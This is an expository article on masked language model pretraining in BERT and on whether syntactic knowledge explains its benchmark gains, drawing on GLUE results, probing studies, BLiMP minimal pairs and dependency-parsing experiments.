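# Syntactic Knowledge and the Gains from Masked Language Model Pretraining

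## What masked language model pretraining is and what the syntactic claim says

Masked language modelling (MLM) trains a neural network on ordinary text by hiding some of the words at random and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *BERT* (2018), basing it on the Cloze test, a 1953 exercise in which readers restore words missing from a passage. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels. Engineers then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

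Networks that go through both stages score much higher than networks of the same design trained only on the labelled examples. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that a network that fills in blanks learns what words mean and also gains syntactic knowledge, meaning information about how words combine into phrases and which word depends on which. On this account, both kinds of knowledge carry over to the task.

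### The Transformer encoder

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, the half in which each word can draw on every other word, before or after it.

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens. Most tokens are whole words, though rarer words may be broken into pieces. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example of *preposterous*, which becomes three tokens. The sentence *The keys to the cabinet are on the table.* has ten tokens, counting the full stop. The network looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and adds a second vector that represents the token's position. Without the second vector, the network would have no information about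 word order.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. Each layer contains attention heads, components that set how much each word draws on each other word. For every token a head computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the token a weighted average of the values:

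$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

Suppose that for the token *are* one head produces a score of 3 for *keys*, 1 for *cabinet* and 0 for each of the other eight tokens. The weights are then about 0.65 for *keys*, 0.09 for *cabinet* and 0.03 for each of the rest. This head would link the verb to its subject and give little weight to the noun next to it. The smaller BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, 144 in all, and nothing in the design requires any of them to behave like this. After the last layer, every token has a vector that depends on the whole sentence.

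### The masking objective

BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, so one or two in the keys sentence. Suppose it picks *are*. It replaces the word with a special mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The network has to predict the original word in every case. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, where the mask symbol never appears. Some words have to be hidden because, in a network that reads in both directions, each word could otherwise "see itself" indirectly through its neighbours, and the prediction would be trivial.

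Write $x$ for the original text, $M$ for the set of positions picked, and $\tilde{x}$ for the text after the replacements. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,M}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

In words, this is the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the true words at the chosen positions. The probability of a vocabulary item $w$ at position $i$ comes from a softmax over the vocabulary, which has 30,000 items in BERT. In simplified form it is

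$$p_\theta(w\mid\tilde{x})=\frac{\exp(u_w\cdot h_i)}{\sum_{v}\exp(u_v\cdot h_i)}$$

where $h_i$ is the token's vector after the last layer and $u_w$ is a vector that the network learns for $w$. If the network gives *are* a probability of 0.6, the blank adds 0.51 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. BERT went through this on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

The keys sentence shows why someone might expect this training to teach syntax. To fill the blank with *are* rather than *is*, the network has to match the verb to *keys*, even though the singular *cabinet* is much closer, so knowing which noun is the subject lowers the loss. Other blanks require less syntactic knowledge. If the procedure hides *cabinet* instead, *keys* already narrows the options to things with locks, regardless of word order.

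### Fine-tuning, GLUE and the gain to be explained

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and replaces the part of the network that predicts words with a small classification layer. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For the pair *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* and *The cabinet is on the table*, the right answer is "neither". The network takes both sentences as one sequence, with a special classification symbol at the front. The symbol's final vector $C$ represents the pair, and the new layer computes $\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$, which gives a probability for each label. With three labels and a vector of 768 numbers, the matrix $W$ has 2,304 new weights, against about 110 million pretrained ones. Training then changes all of them. On the GLUE tasks, Devlin and colleagues made only three passes through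 the labelled data.

Most of this argument depends on the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets. Its website scores each system and ranks it by its average.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
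| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | how close two sentences are in meaning, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| MNLI | whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | whether a sentence follows from a short text | 2,500 |
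| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun takes the place of its ambiguous pronoun | 634 |

Of the nine GLUE tasks, only CoLA tests grammar directly. On the other eight, syntactic knowledge matters only to the extent that it helps with meaning. Systems overtook non-expert humans on GLUE within little more than a year of its release, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a similar benchmark with harder tasks.

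The pretraining gain is the score of a fine-tuned pretrained model minus the score of the same architecture trained on the task from random weights. A clean measurement requires one laboratory to train both models under one procedure, as Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) did in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They used RoBERTa-base, a twelve-layer model with 125 million parameters. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) developed the RoBERTa family, described in *RoBERTa*, by re-running BERT's pretraining with more care over settings and data. The accuracies below are percentages on GLUE's development sets.

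| Task | Pretrained on natural text | Random weights | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.45 | 62.17 | 30.28 |
| MNLI | 86.08 | 65.70 | 20.38 |
| QQP | 91.25 | 81.53 | 9.72 |

The gain differs a lot by task. On QNLI, where guessing scores about 50, the model without pretraining learns very little from 105,000 examples. On QQP it does quite well, so there is less gain for a theory of pretraining to explain.

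Two features of the experiment make the exact sizes of the gains less certain. Sinha and colleagues pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text for 100,000 updates, while the public RoBERTa was trained on 160 gigabytes for 500,000, so their pretrained scores are not those of the model most people use. They also tried the same three small learning rates for every model. Small rates suit a network that needs only light adjustment, but one that starts from random weights might do better with larger rates, in which case the table overstates the gain somewhat. To test the syntactic explanation, they also trained other models on text with its words in random order.

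### From ELMo to BERT, and masked training now

The idea that pretraining on raw text teaches syntax is slightly older than BERT. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ELMo to predict each word of a text from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. ELMo was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Earlier methods gave each word a single fixed vector, so *bank* had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. ELMo's vectors varied with the sentence. Peters and colleagues froze the network, fed its vectors into existing systems for six tasks, and improved on the best published result in all six. The gains varied here too. The score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but only from 88.0 to 88.7 on a test of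 whether one sentence follows from another. They described the vectors as modelling both syntax and semantics, with the lower layer better for parts of speech and the upper layer better for word meaning in context.

OpenAI's GPT, also from 2018, used a Transformer and fine-tuned the whole network instead of freezing it, but it used only the words to the left of each word as context. BERT used the words on both sides. Its larger version scored 80.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, against 72.8 for GPT.

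Masking accounts for less of this improvement than the headline numbers suggest. Devlin and colleagues trained two further versions of the smaller BERT on the same data, one with masking alone and one that predicted the next word from left to right. Both versions left out the standard BERT's other training task, judging whether one passage follows another in a document. On MNLI the masked version scored 83.9 and the left-to-right version 82.1. On QNLI the scores were 84.9 and 84.3. The gap was wide only on MRPC, at 86.5 to 77.5, and on SQuAD, at 87.9 to 77.8. So on MNLI and QNLI, the two GLUE tasks with the largest gains in the table above, next-word prediction did nearly as well as masking. If syntax is behind those gains, either kind of training can probably teach it.

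Next-word training has since overtaken masked training. Modern language models are mostly autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). Masked training is still used for encoders and one family of text generators. Encoders still do much of the routine work in search, document classification and finding names in text, because they are fast and use little compute for the quality they give, according to *moBERTo* (2026), which adapts a recent encoder, ModernBERT, to Portuguese. ModernBERT reads passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. According to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), it was trained on 2 trillion English tokens.

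Masking alone is no longer the obvious way to pretrain even encoders. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that, in experiments at the scale of 100 billion tokens, next-word training followed by masking works better than masking alone. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) applies that order to a Turkish encoder, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) adds a next-word phase to the continued pretraining of existing French and English encoders.

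The text generators are masked diffusion language models, which learn to restore text in which a growing share of the tokens has been replaced by mask symbols. They generate text by starting from masks and filling them in over several steps. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists LLaDA and Dream-7B among the large examples. Masked diffusion dominates among methods that work directly on discrete tokens, though *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a rival method overtakes it on a test of math word problems.

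Research on what Transformers know about syntax has mostly continued to use older models. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the subject and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results.

### How the syntactic claim arose

Before neural networks became dominant, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and decided which expressions refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT had learned abstractions of this kind or was "simply modeling complex co-occurrence statistics", meaning patterns in which words appear together. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on BERT's internal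 vectors and found information for each stage, in roughly the pipeline's order from lower layers to higher ones. They took this as new evidence that such models can represent the "syntactic and semantic abstractions traditionally believed necessary for language processing". Christopher Manning and colleagues made a similar argument in 2020, citing attention heads that follow grammatical relations and tree structure in BERT's vectors.

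Neither of these results explains test scores. Tenney and colleagues wrote that observing a pattern does not show how the model uses it, and they asked for behavioural studies to go with the probing. In 2021 Sinha and colleagues disputed the further claim that BERT scores well because it contains a pipeline. They argued that the models succeed mostly because they capture which words occur together, in combinations more complex than pairs.

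### Four premises and two conclusions

Set out in full, the syntactic explanation needs four things to be true.

1. The pretrained model encodes syntactic structure.
2. It acquired that structure in pretraining.
3. The fine-tuned model uses the structure when it performs the task.
4. Benchmark scores depend on that use.

In the keys sentence, a model encodes syntactic structure if its vectors carry the information that *keys* is the subject of *are*. The premise that models encode such structure has the most support of the four. Graichen and colleagues conclude from their review that Transformers encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge. The models do well on formal matters such as agreement and less well where grammar and meaning interact.

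Chang and Bergen report in their survey that models learn syntactic abilities fairly robustly and early in pretraining. Fine-tuning data also consist of ordinary sentences, and 393,000 MNLI pairs may teach a network a good deal about word order. But a model that starts from random weights can learn the same things from these data, so this knowledge cannot do much to explain the difference between that model and a pretrained one.

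Showing that a model uses information is harder than showing that its vectors contain it, because the layers that produce the answer may not use it. Graichen and colleagues make the same point about probes, and they find that only 19% of studies use interventional methods, which change something inside the model and measure the effect on its behaviour. Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining, and Chang and Bergen cite work in which fine-tuned models lost syntactic information.

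The fourth premise concerns the tests as much as the models. In the MNLI-style pair above, *The cabinet is on the table* shares nearly all its words with *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* but does not follow from it. A benchmark full of such pairs would reward syntactic knowledge. But if pairs that share most of their words nearly always have the label "follows", a model that only counts shared words will score about as well as one with perfect grammar. Wang, Singh and their co-authors designed GLUE to favour models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks, but a benchmark built with that aim can still allow shortcuts.

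Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how much of the pretraining gain syntax explains. Suppose someone could remove a model's syntactic knowledge and leave everything else intact, and call the resulting loss in score $\Delta$. The weak conclusion is that syntax explains some of the gain ($\Delta > 0$), and the strong conclusion is that it explains most of it ($\Delta$ is more than half the gain). On the figures of Sinha and colleagues, the strong conclusion would require $\Delta$ to be more than 15 points on QNLI and more than 10 on MNLI.

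A few test items that can't be answered correctly without parsing the sentence would be enough for the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion requires that a large share of the items that pretrained models get right and untrained models get wrong depend on sentence structure. More or better evidence that models encode syntax does not help establish this.

The effect of removing syntactic knowledge is also harder to isolate than the definition suggests. Knowledge that *keys* is the subject is of little use to a model without knowledge of what keys are, and for many sentences the reverse is also true. Removing either kind of knowledge can therefore eliminate the same part of the gain, so the shares that belong to syntax and to meaning need not add up to 100%.

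## Syntax, meaning and word co-occurrence: how they differ and where they overlap

Most sentences convey the same information in several ways, which makes it hard to remove only syntactic knowledge from a model. In *The chef chopped the onion*, word order shows that the chef did the chopping. The meanings of the words also show this, because onions can't chop. Word co-occurrence supports the same reading, since chefs and onions often appear together in text and the chef nearly always does the chopping.

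Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and depend on one another. In *The chef chopped the onion*, *the* and *onion* form a phrase, *chef* is the subject of *chopped*, and *onion* is its object. *The storm flattened the barn* has the same syntax. Semantics is meaning, both of single words (what an onion is) and of the whole sentence (who did what to what). Co-occurrence statistics describe which words tend to appear together in a sentence, whatever their order. A program can collect them by counting, without a grammar or a dictionary.

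Word co-occurrence counts reflect both syntax and meaning. People write about chefs chopping onions because chefs do chop onions, and a verb like *chopped* rarely appears without a noun for its subject. To find out which of the three a model relies on, researchers need sentences in which syntax, meaning and co-occurrence lead to different answers.

### Four hard cases

*Dog bites man* and *Man bites dog* contain the same words, and only their order shows who bites whom. A method that uses only co-occurrence therefore can't tell them apart. Because dogs bite people far more often than people bite dogs, a method that relies on knowledge of the world takes the dog to be the biter in both sentences and gets the second one wrong.

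Such reversals are rare in ordinary text. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, found that people could guess which of two nouns was the subject of a simple clause and which was the object, in English and in Russian, without word order or context. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, argued that a language model that handles subjects and objects well in ordinary sentences may only have learned which nouns usually act and which are usually acted upon. They therefore swapped the subject and object in real sentences, as in *The onion chopped the chef*. In BERT's higher layers, a noun's vector still depended on its role in the sentence, even though both versions contained the same words. In the lower layers, the noun's usual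 role had more influence.

Subject-verb agreement is a second test. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, co-occurrence doesn't help choose the verb, because a singular and a plural noun are both present. Linguists call *cabinet* an attractor, a noun between subject and verb that has the opposite number. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) reports that recurrent networks, which include ELMo's LSTM, make more errors as the number of attractors grows, and that people also make many more errors when an attractor is present.

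Meaning can also reveal the correct verb form. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example *The dogs playing in the neighborhood park*, followed by either *bark* or *barks*. Parks don't bark, so a reader can choose *bark* without analyzing the sentence's syntax.

Grammatical nonsense removes the cue of which words fit together. English speakers accept Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, as a sentence although it means nothing, but they reject the same words in reverse order. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) built similar test sentences by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. The sentence about the dogs might become *The ideas rowing in the lamp economy*, again with *bark* or *barks*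 as the next word. They tested recurrent networks in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. The networks did worse on the nonsense than on the original sentences, but the drop was smaller than expected if they had relied only on which words fit together.

Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the words in nonsense sentences would hardly ever occur together, so the sentences are unlike anything in a model's training text. Some of the drop in performance may come from that unfamiliarity and not from a lack of syntactic knowledge.

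The last case is a Winograd sentence, a test item in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to: *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him.* Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, explain that to see that *he* is Sid, the reader has to identify Sid as the subject of *explained* and then infer that the person explaining is also the one who fails to convince. Both names fit the context equally well, so co-occurrence doesn't show which one *he* refers to, and in English only word order shows who explained the theory to whom.

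Syntax alone isn't enough either. If *understand* replaces *convince*, *he* refers to Mark, even though the sentence structure stays the same. A model fails on this item if it lacks syntax or knows nothing about explaining and convincing. Models pretrained on shuffled text lose more performance on Winograd items than on most GLUE tasks.

### Word order is one carrier of syntax among several

Linguists call the surface features that show a language's syntax its *coding properties*. Ravishankar and colleagues list word order, agreement between subject and verb, case marking, and function words such as prepositions. Languages use them in different proportions. Finnish and Turkish often mark the subject and the object with case endings, so speakers can vary the order of the two to show what the sentence is about. English depends much more on word order, but it also uses the other devices. For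 instance, *he* and *him* still mark case.

A text with its words in random order still contains some syntax. For example, *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* can be shuffled into *table to the are cabinet the on keys the*. The verb *are* needs a plural subject, and *keys* is the only plural noun, so agreement alone still connects the two. The prepositions *to* and *on* each still need a noun, but the shuffled text no longer shows which noun goes with which preposition. The same nine words also make *The keys on the table are to the cabinet*, which means something different.

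Some of the original order also survives by chance, mostly in short sentences. If a shuffle is completely random, two neighbouring words in a sentence of $n$ words stay next to each other in the same order with probability $1/n$, which is 1 in 5 for a five-word sentence and 1 in 25 for a 25-word sentence. Shuffles that move short runs of words whole preserve much more. People can also use what is left. Ravishankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which scrambled sentences produced about the same response in the brain's language areas as normal ones, as long as words that belong together stayed close to each other. When the scrambling moved those words far apart, the response fell to the level for a list of unconnected words.

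Shuffling text removes some syntactic information but not all of it. If a model pretrained on shuffled text scores about as well as an ordinary model, the remaining information may be part of the reason.

### Dependency trees and attachment scores

To measure how much syntax a method recovers, researchers need a reference description of each sentence. A common one is the dependency tree, which links every word except the root, usually the main verb, to the word it modifies or completes. Whether two words are linked depends on the whole sentence, not just on the two words. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) compares *I see that the crows retreated*, where *crows* is linked to *retreated*, with *The mongoose pursued by crows retreated*, where it isn't.

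The keys sentence has nine words and therefore eight links. In the style of the Stanford Dependencies, a widely used scheme, the root is *are* and the links are these:

| Word | Attaches to | Are the two words neighbours? |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | yes |
| keys | are | no |
| to | keys | yes |
| the | cabinet | yes |
| cabinet | to | no |
| on | are | yes |
| the | table | yes |
| table | on | no |

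An attachment score is the percentage of these links that a method recovers. For the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the link must also have the right direction, so a method that attached *are* to *keys* would get no credit for that link. The undirected version (UUAS) ignores direction, so the link would count as correct.

Attachment scores need a baseline because a very crude method can score well. A program that only links each word to the next one recovers five of the eight links in the keys sentence, a UUAS of 62.5, without any information about English. It misses the link between *keys* and *are*, which determines the form of the verb. The score weights every link equally, so finding the subject of a sentence counts no more than attaching *the* to *table*.

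The reference trees also include some arbitrary choices. Other schemes make *table* the root of this sentence and attach *keys* to it directly. A method that reproduced one scheme perfectly would lose points under another.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Minimal pairs test syntax without a reference tree. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BERT doesn't produce a probability for a whole sentence, but researchers can score a sentence by masking each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities BERT gives the original words.

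Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the two sentences have to be so similar. They treat a sentence $s$ as the result of two things, a message $m$ that someone wants to express and a variable $g$ that is 1 if the person expresses it grammatically and 0 if the person makes an error:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

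A grammatical sentence can be improbable because its message is unlikely. *Cordelia went to the store herself* is grammatical and *He went to the store herself* isn't, but a sentence about some man is much more likely than one about a Cordelia. A model that assigns the second sentence a higher probability may still have learned the grammar. GPT-2, a next-word model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to *The moon emerge* than to *The moons emerge*, presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

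In a good minimal pair both sentences express the same message, so $P(m)$ cancels out. Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability $\epsilon$, and $K$ different errors are equally likely. Under the approximations Hu and colleagues use, the grammatical sentence is then about $K/\epsilon$ times as probable as a version with one error, whether the message is common or bizarre. They tested predictions from this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. When they ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

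The standard collection of such pairs for English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). Its templates generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, covering twelve grammatical phenomena. One pair tests subject-verb agreement with *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. Another tests binding, the rules that decide what a pronoun can refer to, with *Carlos said that Lori helped him* and *Carlos said that Lori helped himself*. Random guessing scores 50%. Individual people agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time, and the majority view of twenty people agreed 96.4%. GPT-2 scored 81.5%.

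Warstadt and colleagues also tested a model built only from counts of word sequences up to five words long. It scored 61.2% overall and 60.3% on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 scored 89.0%. Short-range word statistics therefore help only a little on a test of grammar.

Scores have risen a good deal since. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers and found that the best Transformer matched or beat individual people in 7 of 11 categories. The median score was above 85% for every type of agreement and below 75% for some other categories, including binding and quantifiers.

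BLiMP has two weaknesses as a measure of syntax. First, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that its templates produce sentences with little structural variety and often with implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge implausible sentences such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but answer that both members of a pair are equally implausible, the same argument that Hu and colleagues later made formally. Second, some items deliberately test meaning. For example, the meaning of the quantifiers determines which sentence is acceptable in the pair *No boy knew fewer than six guys* and *No boy knew at most six guys*, so a BLiMP average doesn't measure syntax alone.

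### When the best predictor is a parser

The hard cases are unusual sentences that separate syntax from word co-occurrence. In ordinary text the two overlap, and under some conditions a model needs information about sentence structure to predict words well.

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) studied text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences in which each rule has a probability. A rule might turn a noun phrase into *the* plus a noun 70% of the time, and into *the*, a noun and a prepositional phrase the other 30%. A program generates a sentence by choosing rules at random, according to these probabilities, until only words are left. Words in such text affect one another only through the tree of rules that produced them.

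The Inside-Outside algorithm, introduced in 1979, computes how likely each run of words in a sentence is to form a phrase of a given type. It multiplies the probability that such a phrase would produce those words by the probability of everything around them. Zhao and colleagues proved that on text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, the algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked-prediction loss. The ideal statistics for such text can be computed by parsing, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model learned statistics or syntax.

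The result doesn't show that BERT parses. A Transformer that runs the algorithm exactly for a grammar of English newspaper text needs 1,600 attention heads per layer, and BERT has 12. Zhao and colleagues found an approximate version that needs only 15 and still reaches about 70 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the method finds. But this version uses two layers per word, or about 50 for a 25-word sentence. Real text also differs from text generated by a grammar, because its words depend on each other through topic and meaning as well as through the tree.

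### Masked prediction as a map of which words depend on which

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, tried to explain how random masking could teach syntax in real text. They had found that masks resembling the later task explain little of the gain from pretraining, so they looked for something that any mask would teach. Their argument starts from an older statistical method.

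Masked language modelling is nearly the same as a method for finding which variables in a set depend on each other directly. The method predicts each variable from all the others and checks which of them help. If a variable adds nothing once the rest are known, it has no direct link to the variable being predicted. Doing this for every variable produces a graph of direct dependences. In masked language modelling, the variables are the words of a sentence.

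Words also depend on each other indirectly. In a text about kitchens, *onion*, *knife* and *chef* are all likely, so each of them predicts the others whether or not the grammar connects them. Zhang and Hashimoto treat the topic as a hidden variable and get rid of its effect by holding the rest of the sentence fixed. Let $c$ be the sentence with the words at positions $i$ and $j$ both hidden. The conditional mutual information between the two words is

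$$I(x_i;x_j\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{x_i,x_j\mid c}\left[\log p(x_i\mid x_j,c)-\log p(x_i\mid c)\right]$$

This is how much learning one word improves the prediction of the other, on average, when everything else is visible. The term $p(x_i\mid c)$ is the average of $p(x_i\mid x_j,c)$ over the words that could appear at position $j$.

Suppose someone hides *keys* and *are* in the keys sentence. For simplicity, let the noun be *key* or *keys* and the verb *is* or *are*, each equally likely, with the verb always matching the noun. Learning the noun raises the probability of the right verb from 0.5 to 1, so the conditional mutual information is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If someone hides *cabinet* and *are* instead, *keys* is visible and the verb has to be *are* whether the other blank holds *cabinet* or *cabinets*, so the conditional mutual information is zero. By this measure, *are* is directly linked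 to its subject but not to the noun beside it.

The hidden topic affects the measure less when the visible words make the topic clearer. Zhang and Hashimoto proved that its remaining effect is at most twice the uncertainty about the topic after reading the rest of the sentence. This uncertainty is small in a long sentence about cooking but may be large in a four-word sentence.

All of this uses the true probabilities $p$ of English, which nobody has. BERT supplies approximate ones, $p_\theta$. If $\hat I_\theta$ is the same quantity computed with the model's probabilities, then

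$$\left|\hat I_\theta-I\right|\le\mathbb{E}_{x_j}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_i\mid x_j,c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_j,c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It equals the masked-prediction loss minus a constant, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Lowering the loss in training therefore also lowers the upper limit on the error in the estimated dependences.

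The proof covers only statistical dependence and does not require the direct dependences between words to be grammatical. Zhang and Hashimoto suggest that they are, with the hidden variable representing shared meaning and the sparse direct links representing syntax. They tested this idea by comparing the links with reference trees.

For each pair of words in a sentence, they hid both and had BERT fill in one blank, then the other given the first, and so on for 2,000 steps. This technique, Gibbs sampling, yields likely pairs of words, and averaging over them gives the estimate of $\hat I_\theta$. They then connected all the words of the sentence into the tree whose links had the largest total $\hat I_\theta$. A sentence of ten words has 45 possible pairs, and the tree uses nine of them. The procedure used no labelled syntax.

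### The parsing test

Zhang and Hashimoto used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with reference trees derived from hand annotation. The main test had 389 sentences of up to ten words, and a smaller one had 200 sentences averaging 24 words. The figures are undirected unlabeled attachment scores (UUAS).

| Method | Up to 10 words | Average of 24 words |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.50 | 9.14 |
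| Plain mutual information | 33.94 | 28.05 |
| Conditional, using only the words actually in the sentence | 52.44 | 44.75 |
| Linking neighbours | 54.13 | 47.69 |
| Klein and Manning's parser (2004) | 55.91 | 48.76 |
| Conditional mutual information | 58.74 | 50.62 |

Plain mutual information, a co-occurrence statistic, measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. It does little better than a random tree on the short sentences. The gap between its score and 58.74 exaggerates what conditioning adds, because Zhang and Hashimoto collected the plain counts only from short sentences in the newspaper's training portion, a tiny sample compared with BERT's 3.3 billion words of training text. Hoover and colleagues estimated the same kind of statistic from word vectors trained on the same text as BERT, and got between 42 and 46 on the short sentences.

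The claim to have beaten Klein and Manning's classic parser also needs a qualification, because it depends on the lower of two reported scores. The parser learns from sentences without trees, but it receives the correct part of speech for every word. Zhang and Hashimoto retrained it with a public implementation and got 55.91. Hoover and colleagues note that Klein and Manning reported 63.7 for *Wall Street Journal* sentences of this length. Klein and Manning used a larger set of sentences, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

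The overall score does not show the large differences between types of link. Zhang and Hashimoto measured each type separately on 5,000 further sentences. The table gives the percentage of each type that each method recovered, with examples added.

| Type of link | Example | Conditional mutual information | Linking neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and a verb that completes it | *wants* – *leave* in *wants to leave* | 48.18 | 9.93 |
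| Two words joined by *and* or *or* | *bread* – *butter* in *bread and butter* | 43.36 | 7.58 |
| Verb and direct object | *chopped* – *onion* | 58.96 | 30.33 |
| Verb and subject | *chef* – *chopped* | 55.87 | 48.69 |
| Parts of a number phrase | *3.2* – *billion* | 50.55 | 92.62 |
| Noun and possessive ending | *chef* – *'s* | 72.00 | 97.78 |
| First of two joined words and *and* or *or* | *bread* – *and* | 31.39 | 41.10 |

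The method does worst, relative to the baseline, on number phrases, whose parts are nearly always adjacent, so linking neighbours is almost always right. Knowing that a figure is 3.2 barely helps predict whether *million* or *billion* follows, so the statistical link is weak even though the grammatical one is clear. Some other errors come from different definitions of a link. In one sentence with *either* and *or*, the method linked those two words, which is statistically reasonable, while the reference tree attached *or* to the noun before it.

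### What a margin of under five points shows

The margin over linking neighbouring words is 4.61 points on the short sentences and 2.93 on the longer ones. A ten-word sentence has nine links, so 4.61 points is about one more correct link in every two or three sentences. This is weak evidence that masked prediction recovers syntax in general.

The margin understates how different the two kinds of tree are. Linking neighbours recovers every reference link between adjacent words and none of the others. These adjacent links make up 54% of the total. Trees built from conditional mutual information miss some of them but recover some distant links. If they recovered 80% of the adjacent links, for example, they would have to recover about a third of the rest to reach 58.74. The distant links include many of the objects and clauses that determine who did what.

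But meaning also helps most in identifying objects. Zhang and Hashimoto attribute their good result on objects to the fact that a verb limits what its object can be. *Chopped* makes *onion* a likely object and *Tuesday* an unlikely one. This depends on what chopping is as much as on grammar, so recovering the link between verb and object shows that syntax and meaning coincide there, but doesn't show that BERT has learned the syntax separately.

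Hoover and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment at about the same time and got weaker results. They used only the words actually in the sentence, without averaging over alternatives. On the same set of 389 short sentences, their best models scored about 53, the same as linking neighbours. Zhang and Hashimoto reported a similar 52.44 for that measure, so the whole margin over linking neighbours depends on the averaging step. On 1,700 sentences of all lengths, the larger BERT scored 47 and linking neighbours scored 49. The larger BERT found 13% of the links between words that weren't adjacent, compared with 21% for the smaller BERT and 10% for random trees. Across 20 languages, the scores were mostly close to those for linking neighbours, or below them.

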